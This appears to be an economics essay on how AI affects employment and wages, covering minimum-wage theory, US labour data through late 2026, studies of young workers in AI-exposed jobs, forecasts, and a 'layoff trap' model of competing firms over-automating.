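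Comparisons with other states have a different problem. A chain may develop an AI ordering system because of high wages in California, but once it has paid to develop the system, it can use it in Texas too. Restaurants in Texas would then also need fewer people, so comparing the two states would make the law seem less harmful than it was. Some evidence suggests that minimum wages encourage this kind of development. Research described by the Cato Institute examined minimum wage increases between 1987 and 2017 and found that larger ones led companies based in the state to apply for more automation patents.

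### When a higher minimum costs no jobs

Many studies find that minimum wages eliminate few jobs or none. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) collected estimates from 88 studies and concluded that most suggest a fairly modest effect on jobs. In *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023) followed fast-food restaurants over seven years as minimum wages rose to $15. Pay increased substantially and employment did not fall.

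Employers' market power could explain this. Suppose a restaurant employs 10 people at $12 an hour, and an eleventh would bring in $18 an hour. To attract her, the owner would have to offer $13 and give everyone else the same raise. Hiring her would cost $23 an hour, $13 for her pay and $10 for the raises, so the owner doesn't hire her. If the law sets a minimum of $15, the owner has to pay the first 10 workers that much anyway, and the eleventh adds only $15 an hour. If enough people want the job, the owner hires her, and the minimum wage has raised both pay and employment.

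Economists call this situation monopsony. It can arise even in a town with several employers, because people may stay in a badly paid job when moving is difficult or they don't know of a better one. Wiltshire and colleagues found that fewer workers left their jobs after the increases, and that wages at McDonald's rose faster than prices. Both results suggest the restaurants had been paying less than they could afford. Dube also found a sharp fall in the rate at which workers left Californian fast-food jobs.

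Neumark, who co-wrote several of the studies that found job losses, disputes the evidence for small effects. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reworked a well-known study that had found no job losses from 138 American minimum-wage increases. That study measured employment as jobs per resident, which can rise while jobs disappear. If a state loses 2% of its jobs and 3% of its people, for example, jobs per resident go up by about 1%. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population constant and included jobs at all wages, they found significant losses. Their correction makes sense if the minimum wage drove people away, but dividing by the current population was the better choice if people left for other reasons.

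However that dispute ends, market power protects jobs only while machines are expensive. The restaurant owner could afford $15 because the eleventh worker brought in $18. If a machine can do her work for $12, the owner has no reason to pay a person more than $12, no matter how much the work brings in. The decades of evidence that minimum wages eliminate few jobs come mostly from a time when no machine could do those jobs so cheaply.

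### What carries over to AI

A standard formula in Dube and Lindner (2024), in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, shows how better machines change the trade between pay and jobs. In a competitive market, a 1% rise in wages changes employment by this percentage:

−(1 − s)·σ − s·η

Here s is labour's share of production costs, σ measures how easily firms can replace people with machines, and η measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. The first term covers jobs that machines take over, and the second covers jobs that disappear because the firm sells less.

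Owen estimates that a 25% rise in labour costs raises a fast-food restaurant's total costs by about 9%, which puts s at 0.36. Suppose η is 1. If replacing people is hard and σ is only 0.3, a 10% rise in wages cuts employment by about 5.5% and raises total pay by 4%. If AI makes replacement much easier and σ rises to 2, the same wage rise cuts employment by about 16% and lowers total pay by 8%. The same minimum wage that used to raise workers' total pay could therefore start to lower it.

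How factories respond to minimum wages is a poor guide to the size of this effect for AI, because robots are still expensive. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. For most manual work, even a large rise in the minimum wage would leave people cheaper than robots.

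For tasks that AI can do on a computer, the opposite problem is more likely. Once an AI system can handle, for 50 cents, a request that takes a person ten minutes, the person would have to work for $3 an hour to match it. Few people in rich countries would accept that, even if the law allowed it. This case corresponds to the $6 machine in the table. Cutting the minimum wage would lower some people's pay without saving these jobs.

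Ordinary minimum-wage laws usually cover only employees, so they don't stop a self-employed driver's earnings from falling as robotaxis take passengers. An employer who can't lower a cashier's pay, however, may eliminate her job.

Most office workers earn far more than the minimum wage. An accountant on $40 an hour could lose half her pay and still earn as much as a fast-food worker in California. But a contract or union agreement may prevent her employer from cutting her pay, or the employer may be unwilling to because a cut would anger her colleagues and drive good people away. If AI can do her work for $30 an hour and the firm won't offer her less than $40, she loses her job just as she would under a legal minimum of $40. She may also refuse a lower offer if she can earn more elsewhere.

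A worker's salary may itself attract automation. Daron Acemoglu and Jonas Loebbing, an economist interviewed in LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026), argue that firms have often automated mid-paid work because it was the most profitable to automate. Those workers were expensive even without a minimum wage.

Salary customs and contracts are weaker wage floors than a law. Contracts expire, and a firm can offer recruits less than it pays existing staff. As AI lowers pay in other jobs, the accountant's reservation wage falls, and her pay can fall with it. Until pay falls, a firm may hire fewer beginners, as software companies seem to have done.

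## The United States labour market since 2022

If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, as software companies seem to have done, an economy could lose many jobs without many dismissals. American figures for late 2026 fit this pattern, though AI is only one of several possible causes. Most studies of whether AI is responsible start from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### Few layoffs and little hiring

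In the last week of November 2026, 181,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since May 1969, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (2026). Adjustments for the Thanksgiving holiday may have distorted that week's figure, but the four-week average was only 194,000. Earlier in the month, economists at Goldman Sachs had called an average of 195,000 the lowest on record. The labour force was about half as large in 1969, so claims are now far lower relative to the number of workers.

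Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. If AI had put large numbers of experienced office workers out of work, the graduate rate should have risen.

Unemployment fell even though about 120,000 fewer people were in work than a year earlier, because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) had shrunk by about a million. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that net immigration is close to zero, so by most estimates 47,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment from rising. There is little sign that displaced workers have given up looking. Only 328,000 people outside the labour force said they wanted a job but believed there were none for them, and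 that number fell in November.

*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October employers hired workers at a rate of 3.4% of total employment and laid off 1%, near the lowest layoff rate on record. Fewer people were quitting, too. Such a labour market favours people who already have a job over those looking for their first. Job openings rose in October, especially in finance and professional services, where AI can do much of the work, but employment in finance was still 129,000 below its May 2025 peak.

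According to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. Inflation alone could explain that, and an average for the whole economy can't show whether AI contributed.

### The missing office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, an estimated 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes this estimate to a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

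RAISE US is a nonprofit organisation with more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It therefore has a reason to draw attention to AI's effects, but its researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without AI. The labour force is no longer growing as it was then, which would hold back employment even if no firm used AI. But this can't easily explain why office jobs disappeared while other jobs increased.

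The researchers conclude that the missing workers were never hired. A gap of 1.5 million jobs over the three and a half years since April 2023 is about 35,000 jobs a month. American employers hire about 5.4 million people a month, so hiring 0.7% fewer would produce that gap without any extra layoffs.

There are some signs that AI is involved. In industries that use it widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3–8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is still small. If entry-level work normally made up 20% of advertisements, its share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

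Productivity growth in information, professional services and finance, the three industries that use AI most, has also risen from 2.2% to 5% a year since 2022, according to an analyst cited by Wilkins (2026) in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*. Productivity is output per unit of work, so it rises when people produce more, but also when a firm produces the same amount with fewer people. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that AI has made these industries more successful.

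### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American supplier of payroll software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to track individual workers monthly until September 2025. It compared occupations by their exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of more experienced workers stayed stable.

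The comparison accounts for anything that affects a whole firm at once, such as a drop in sales. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology firms and occupations that people can do from home. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks instead of helping people with them, as we would expect if AI were the cause.

A 16% relative decline could arise if employment grew by 5% in exposed occupations and by 25% in the others, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of an accountant also leaves the exposed group one worker smaller and the comparison group one larger, and both changes widen the gap.

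*How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reviews later evidence on the same question. An August 2026 revision of the payroll study put the gap at 19%. Another researcher, Tucker, found a decline of 12.4% among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, which had raised borrowing costs.

AI is probably not responsible for the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for workers' education, and part of it opened before generative AI was available. Similar gaps appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when AI can't have been the reason. But when the payroll researchers adjusted for conditions at each firm, they found that the decline became statistically clear only in 2024. They also found no sign that exposed occupations are especially sensitive to interest rates, although their test was indirect. AI has probably made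 it harder for some young people to get office jobs, but nobody has measured the effect well.

The young people affected may not appear in the unemployment figures. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, studied new graduates by the subject of their degree. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. The low unemployment rate for graduates also excludes everyone under 25.

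In the payroll data, employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations, but pay did not fall much. The graduates' lower earnings are compatible with that, because some graduates never entered those occupations. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. In the occupations that use Claude most, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The effect on wages was largest for the lowest earners and absent for the highest. Low pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of this slowdown might have happened without AI.

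### Studies that find no effect, and what they could miss

The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly looked for a connection between AI and employment. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found none, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Employment and unemployment were unrelated to its measures of AI use, and changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival. Esposito and Zhang also found no difference between industries more and less exposed to AI in the jobs that American workplaces created and eliminated up to early 2026.

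In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to official records of their earnings and hours, and found effects close to zero. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law is unlikely to be the reason. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has also fallen in Denmark, but Meng and Chen note that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use. This is evidence against AI being the cause of the similar American decline, though employers might hire fewer beginners because they expect to use AI later.

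Results for the whole workforce can be close to zero even if the result for young workers is right. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold one in twelve of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their number falls by 16% and the number of other workers stays the same, total employment in that occupation falls by only 1.3%.

Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss such studies could miss. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours by doing so. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would be only about 2% lower. Among 164 million workers, the saved time is equivalent to roughly 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs.

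To test whether this could have happened unnoticed, they assume that employment in each occupation responds to AI like this:

change in log employment = −q · h

Here h is the share of the occupation's working time that people spend using AI, and q measures how strongly employment responds to that use. If AI has no effect on employment, q is zero. Workers save about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using AI, so q would be 0.36 if employers converted all the saved time into job cuts.

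Meng and Chen then repeated the Yale comparison with data from the government's monthly household survey. The results were consistent with no effect, but ruled out only values of q above 0.39. In an occupation where people use AI for 15% of their working time, a q of 0.36 would mean about 5% fewer jobs, which the survey is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. A second comparison of this kind ruled out only values above 0.45. A third, which used a different survey and covered 686 occupations, could not rule out full conversion of the saved time either, and its margin of error would have to shrink by at least half to do so.

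These limits depend on strong assumptions, including that employment responds equally strongly in every occupation and that exposure is a good guide to how much people use AI. The researchers also made some choices after seeing the results. But their main point follows from how little time AI has saved so far. The Yale analysis is consistent with AI having caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, though a loss of ten million jobs would be much easier to detect. The null results are therefore good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weak evidence against the loss of one or two million jobs.

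### Why there have been so few layoffs

AI may have caused few layoffs because people still use it for only about one working hour in sixteen. That leaves open why they don't use it more, given what it can do, and why employers have kept staff whose work it already makes easier.

#### Waiting for a recession

Goldman Sachs expects AI layoffs to come with the next downturn. Its economist Joseph Briggs examined decades of data on how technology replaced workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national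 unemployment.

One reason could be that a profitable company has little need for a painful reorganisation. When sales fall, it has to cut costs anyway, and it starts with the work that machines can do. It then finds that it doesn't need to refill those jobs when customers return. Under the break-even rule, AI can be cheaper for years before a firm switches to it.

History supports this explanation for routine work, but it doesn't account for the decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, which happened while the economy was growing. Young workers in those occupations also fell behind in earlier recessions, when AI was not a factor. If they fall behind again in the next recession, economists may have trouble separating the effect of AI from that of the recession.

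Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman doesn't forecast a recession for 2027.

#### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy gradually over decades, as electricity did. On this view, there are no mass layoffs waiting for some event to set them off. Narayanan argues that as AI takes over the core tasks of a job, people spend more of their time on checking and supervision. He expects AI to do for mental work what cranes did for physical work. People still build skyscrapers, but they no longer carry the steel.

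The share of working hours in which people use AI has risen slowly, which fits this view well. The claim that the human work around AI will grow, such as checking what it produces, is more doubtful. At the software company that doubled its output, AI also took over much of the checking. Unlike a crane, which can't learn to supervise a building site, AI may learn to supervise the work too.

Employers can also change jobs without cutting them. In the job advertisements that Wang and colleagues studied, senior jobs changed first, mainly because employers advertised for different kinds of senior staff. In junior jobs, the tasks changed as well. Most of these changes do not show up in counts of employees.

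#### Managers who keep their staff

Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering explanation from the political writer Richard Hanania. Even if AI can write the reports and fill in the spreadsheets, a middle manager may want people to boss around, allies in office politics, or someone to share the blame when things go wrong. Managers also dislike feeling guilty about dismissing people. Hanania thinks such motives limit how efficient an economy can become.

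He does not measure how common these motives are, but they would explain rather well why the figures show few layoffs and little hiring, with young people harmed most. A manager may feel loyal to the people she works with but owe nothing to applicants, so she may let AI replace only the people who leave. Her loyalty would stop protecting staff in a recession, when somebody above her decides how many people to lay off.

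#### Losses that come before gains

Esposito and Zhang explain why job losses from AI may appear in payroll statistics before the jobs it creates. A software company that already has customers can almost immediately start using AI to answer their questions. Someone who uses AI to start a new business still has to finish the product, find customers and win their trust before hiring anybody.

The size of the dip depends on how quickly AI improves. In their model, a sudden improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6% straight away. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, which is closer to what has happened so far, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. A quarter of a percent of American employment is about 400,000 jobs, too few for the studies above to detect. Esposito and Zhang admit that their model predicts their finding of no difference between industries,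 but that the finding would be the same if AI had no effect.

There are early signs of the job creation they expect. Recent studies find that applications and registrations for new businesses have risen by 10–20% in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a company. Many of these businesses may never employ anyone but their founders. The recovery in the model also depends on new businesses needing human staff, as they did when computers spread.

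### Forecasts

In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment was 4.0%. For the rate to reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise from 6.9 million to about 17 million, or by about 240,000 a month. No such rise has begun, though it is possible, since unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years around the recession of 2008–09.

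Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs has been somewhat more accurate. The gap of 16–19% for young workers in the most exposed occupations is in the direction he predicted, though it is far from a loss of half, and AI may have caused only some of it. He could also prove right about entry-level jobs and wrong about unemployment, if young people who can't get office jobs find worse ones.

Goldman's forecast is less dramatic. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers if it eventually raises productivity by 15%, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025 he and a colleague had estimated displacement of 6–7%, assuming the same productivity gain. In June 2026 he described the 9% as 15 million workers who would move to new positions over a decade, so the figure doesn't measure how many people will stay unemployed.

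If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, 125,000 would lose their jobs each month. American employers already lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so this would increase layoffs by only 8%. The displacement would be much more visible if most of it happened in one or two recessions, as Briggs expects, and the displaced workers would then be looking for work when few employers were hiring.

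Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They attach no probabilities to these paths and stress that none of them is a prediction. In the modest scenario, American output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher. In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3% higher, and employment in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, falls by about 4%. When the researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, the typical answers led to roughly the same result as the substantial scenario.

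In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output is 32% higher than without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI, but wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because AI makes the economy richer without doing physical work. Labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%. If the share would have stayed at 60% without AI, total pay for work is about 1% lower than it would have been, so practically all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

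Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so the calm labour market of 2026 is compatible with all of them. The model leaves out recessions and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. If Goldman is right about when companies automate, the losses in the more severe scenarios could arrive much more suddenly than in the model.

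## Competing firms, and whether market pressure alone is enough

When many companies replace workers with AI, they also lose some of their own sales, because people who lose their jobs have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition leads companies to replace workers even when they can foresee these lost sales and would all be more profitable if they held back.

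### The layoff trap

The model has N identical firms, and at first people do every task. AI can do any task for less, so a firm that automates a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The firm also has to integrate the AI into its business, which gets harder with each task. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs k·α, where k measures how difficult integration is.

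Each automated task displaces one worker. She replaces a share η of her lost wage, w, with other income, such as a new job or a benefit. Workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell, so each automated task costs the firms as a group this much in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms sell at the same price and share the loss equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps the whole saving, s, but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. It keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost as much as the firm gains from it, which happens when

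α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers replace 30% of the income they lose. If a task pays $100, the firm saves $70 by automating it. The worker is $70 worse off and spends $35 less in the sector. Suppose also that k equals the wage, so that integrating the last task would cost $100. With ten firms, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 in sales for each task, so it keeps automating until integrating another task would cost more than $66.50. The table shows the results for different numbers of firms, with profits and incomes per $100 of the original wage bill.

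| | Firms deciding together | Two rivals | Ten rivals | Very many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 52.5% | 66.5% | 70% |
| Gain in profit | $6.13 | $4.59 | $1.16 | $0 |
| Workers' income, with replacement | $75.50 | $63.25 | $53.45 | $51.00 |

A monopolist would automate 35%, as would firms that decide together. With very many rivals, firms automate twice as much and gain nothing, because they save $49 but lose $24.50 in sales and spend $24.50 on integration.

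Layoffs by a firm's rivals reduce its sales even if it automates less itself. Its most profitable level of automation is the same whether its rivals automate everything or nothing, so foreseeing their layoffs gives it no reason to automate less.

Firms in this basic version automate only because each keeps the saving and shares the loss with the others. None of them loses customers to a cheaper rival. In an extension where AI also produces more per task than a person does, each firm automates even more to take sales from the others, but none gains market share because they all do it.

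The conflict between one firm's interest and the interest of all firms depends on integration being difficult. If k fell from $100 to $35, firms deciding together would automate every task, and so would competing firms. Every worker would then lose her job, even though competition had not made firms automate more than they would have chosen together. In the harshest case in the paper, integration is free and full automation leaves every firm worse off than no automation. This requires AI to save less per task than the firms lose in sales, which becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper, because the saving grows and the lost sales stay the same.

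### Why a tax changes the choice and other policies don't

To change how much a firm automates, a policy has to change what the firm gains from the next task. A basic income gives people more to spend, but a firm gets its share of that spending whether or not it automates. A tax on profits doesn't work either. A firm that keeps 75% of its profit keeps 75% of the saving and bears 75% of the costs, so the same choice is still best. (This assumes that it can deduct everything it spends on AI.)

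Ten firms could agree to stop at automating 35% of their tasks. But if one secretly went on to 66.5%, it would earn another $4.96 per $100 of wages and cost each of the others about $1.10. The others would find it hard to tell how much work its AI was doing. If only five firms joined the agreement, they would still automate 52.5%, and the rest would carry on at 66.5%.

Firms that compete for years might keep such an agreement by threatening to automate more if anyone broke it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this, partly because automation is hard to reverse. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes some companies that have reversed it, including Ford, which hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control disappointed. But a firm whose AI works well has much less reason to reverse its automation.

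The automation tax charges each firm ℓ(1 − 1/N) for each task it automates, which equals the sales its rivals lose. With ten firms, the tax is $31.50 per task. This cuts a firm's gain from automating a task from $66.50 to $35, so the firm stops at 35% of tasks. The government can spend the revenue on retraining, which helps displaced workers replace more of their income and lowers the tax needed later. Retraining alone, or giving workers a share of profits, would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it.

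Paying firms $31.50 for each task they leave to people would affect their choice in the same way, but it would cost the government money instead of raising it.

Collecting the tax would be difficult. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records, and admit that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. A harder problem is that all the firms in the model begin with human staff, so it is obvious when AI has replaced someone. But a company that uses AI from its first day never displaces its own workers. Taxing only displacement would therefore give it an advantage over older firms. Taxing all use of AI would also penalise firms for using AI that helps people do their jobs.

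### Whether the spending really disappears

The basic model assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Changing this assumption makes little difference. If owners spent 30% of their profits there, ten rival firms would automate 65.2% of their tasks instead of 66.5%. The model still assumes that the money firms pay for AI and its integration leaves the sector for good. In a whole economy, that money is income for engineers, chip makers and power companies, who also buy things.

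Suppose everyone spends half of their income in the sector, and AI that costs $30 takes over a task that a worker was paid $100 to do. If the worker finds no other income, she spends $50 less. The owner gains $70 and spends $35 of it, and the AI supplier receives $30 and spends $15, so total spending in the sector stays the same. The trap therefore requires the people who gain the money to spend a smaller share of it in the sector than the workers did. This is plausible, since rich people save a larger share of their income, but their savings may also pay for new factories and data centres.

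Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because people laid off in one industry buy less from all the others. They are right about the workers, but the extra spending by owners and suppliers also reaches other industries.

The assumption about replacement income matters even more. If displaced workers replaced 80% of their lost wages instead of 30%, firms deciding together would automate 60% of tasks and a very large number of competing firms would automate 70%, a much smaller gap. At 100%, the gap would disappear. If workers moved to better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Tax Research UK (2026), in a mostly sympathetic comment on the paper, notes this exception but thinks few real labour markets would meet the condition.

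The 30% figure is only illustrative. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses, which supports a figure below 100% but not one as low as 30%. The share could also rise over time as people retrained, or fall if so many lost their jobs at once that they had to compete for the same few openings.

The economist Brian Albrecht makes a more basic objection, but to a scenario from Citrini Research that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. In that scenario, layoffs and falling spending feed each other with "no natural brake". Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that prices are the brake, because people buy more as things get cheaper. He adds that an economy can't grow while every kind of spending in it shrinks.

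This is a good answer to the worry about an endless spiral, but the layoff trap is a different problem. In the model, prices already fall enough for firms to sell everything they make, yet firms still automate too much for their own good. Falling prices make the outcome less bad than it looks, because customers who keep their income get the same goods for less. The paper's measure of losses counts profits and wages in dollars and leaves out this benefit.

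*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the same conflict in a whole economy, where workers spend everything they earn and owners save and invest part of their income. If the central bank does nothing, automation can still cause a slump. Workers buy less, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output falls even though technology has improved. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom, first in investment and later in consumption. Workers eventually consume more than before, although they receive a smaller share of income.

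The central bank may not manage this alone. Automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay, real wages have to fall through inflation. Later, demand may become so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They don't predict a slump, and their results suggest that governments can do a lot about the danger of lost spending. The fall in labour's share of income is harder to avoid, because it also happens in the boom.

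### What happened at Block

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the clearest sign of a layoff trap would be mass layoffs together with falling profits. They accept that displacement hasn't been large or fast enough to produce this. As evidence that firms are moving towards such a trap, they cite Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App. In February 2026 Block announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

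Block had other reasons to cut jobs. Its staff had grown from 3,835 to 12,430 between 2019 and 2022, and its share price had fallen 40% since early 2025, according to Small's *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People* (2026). The company had already capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, The Decoder reports. According to Payment Expert (2026), Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built two separate company structures instead of one. But he also wrote on X that blaming the layoffs on over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", Fortune (2026) reports. Even after the cuts, Block has over 50% more employees than in 2019.

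Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, defends the AI explanation by pointing to gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019. Block now aims for more than $2 million. But cutting 40% of the staff raises this figure by two thirds, whether or not AI does any of their work. Fortune quotes Dorsey as saying that he and his colleagues arrived at the 40% by imagining they were building the company today with the latest AI tools. He said they asked how few people they would need to keep the service running, satisfy regulators and meet their promises to investors. That exercise would also identify people the company had never needed. AI may well have allowed deeper cuts, but nobody outside Block can tell how much deeper.

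The economist Claudia Sahm disputes Dorsey's prediction in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), arguing that Block isn't representative of American businesses and that it had other options. Nine months after the announcement, layoffs across the economy were still close to their lowest rate on record.

Block is also a poor example of the trap. Its 4,000 former employees spend their money across the economy, so Block and its rivals would lose little revenue if they spent less. Pressure from investors may have mattered more than competition for customers. Bussewitz reports that some companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, so people can lose their jobs because of AI before it can do their work.

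### When pay falls before employment

The basic layoff-trap model holds wages fixed, so workers can't keep their jobs by accepting less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider wages that fall as firms automate, and find that this reduces automation without removing the conflict. In the example with ten rivals, the wage would have to fall from $100 to about $31, which many people would refuse to work for, before firms stopped automating altogether.

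*Organizing Intelligence* examines how far pay falls before people leave. In its main example, six coders, six writers and two coordinators can form firms with each other or with AI. Coders and writers need each other because a product requires both skills, and coordinators help larger teams work together. Anyone can rent any number of copies of an AI system for 1 unit each. People who don't work get 0.25, their reservation wage. New firms enter whenever they can make a profit.

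When AI firms enter the market, they lower the price of what everyone sells. If AI matches the average person, the price falls by about a third, and human pay falls with it. Nobody leaves, because even the lower pay is far above 0.25, the level below which people would leave. The table shows the results for more capable AI.

| AI's abilities | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | People employed, of 14 |
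|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Average at tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Better than anyone at tasks, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Average at tasks, better than anyone at coordination | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Better than anyone at both | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

In the last row, the coders and writers have lost over 90% of their pay but all still have jobs, so employment figures would show only that two coordinators had stopped working.

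People leave much earlier if they have a better alternative, represented here by a reservation wage of 1 instead of 0.25. If people and AI work in the same firm, the firm then replaces its specialists gradually as AI gets better at tasks, from 4.6 to none. If they work in separate firms, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI firms become cheaper, and then all lose them at once. Their pay has fallen only from 1.14 to 1 by then, so there is little warning.

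For people and AI in separate firms, the model gives a simple rule:

pay = the reservation wage or (cost of an AI copy × output per person / output per copy), whichever is higher

In the example, a specialist in a well-balanced team produces about 13.8 units. If a copy costs 1 and the reservation wage is also 1, specialists leave when a copy produces more than 13.8 units. With a reservation wage of 0.25, they would stay until a copy produced about 55. Specialists who leave for an alternative worth 1 are better off than those who keep working for 0.27, so higher employment doesn't always mean workers are better off.

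The model keeps the reservation wage fixed, although AI could lower that too. It also leaves out the drop in customers' spending when wages fall, which is the problem studied in the layoff-trap model. The numbers come from an invented economy of 14 people and are not a forecast.

Today's AI is poor at the coordination that causes the sudden losses. In research that *Organizing Intelligence* cites, doubling the number of AI agents on a team raised output by only about 40–60%. New companies built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups. Jobs and earnings have fallen on freelancing websites, where people mostly work alone and so aren't protected by their skill at working with others.

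### What competition needs besides

Loyalty or habit may be part of the reason there have been so few layoffs, and competition makes it harder for managers to keep staff on those grounds. A new firm that runs on AI has no staff to be loyal to. If it takes customers from older firms, people lose work even though no manager decided to replace them with AI. This makes it more plausible that cheaper AI will lead to lost jobs, but only in work that AI does more cheaply. For example, competition gives a bakery no reason to buy a camera system that costs more than it saves.

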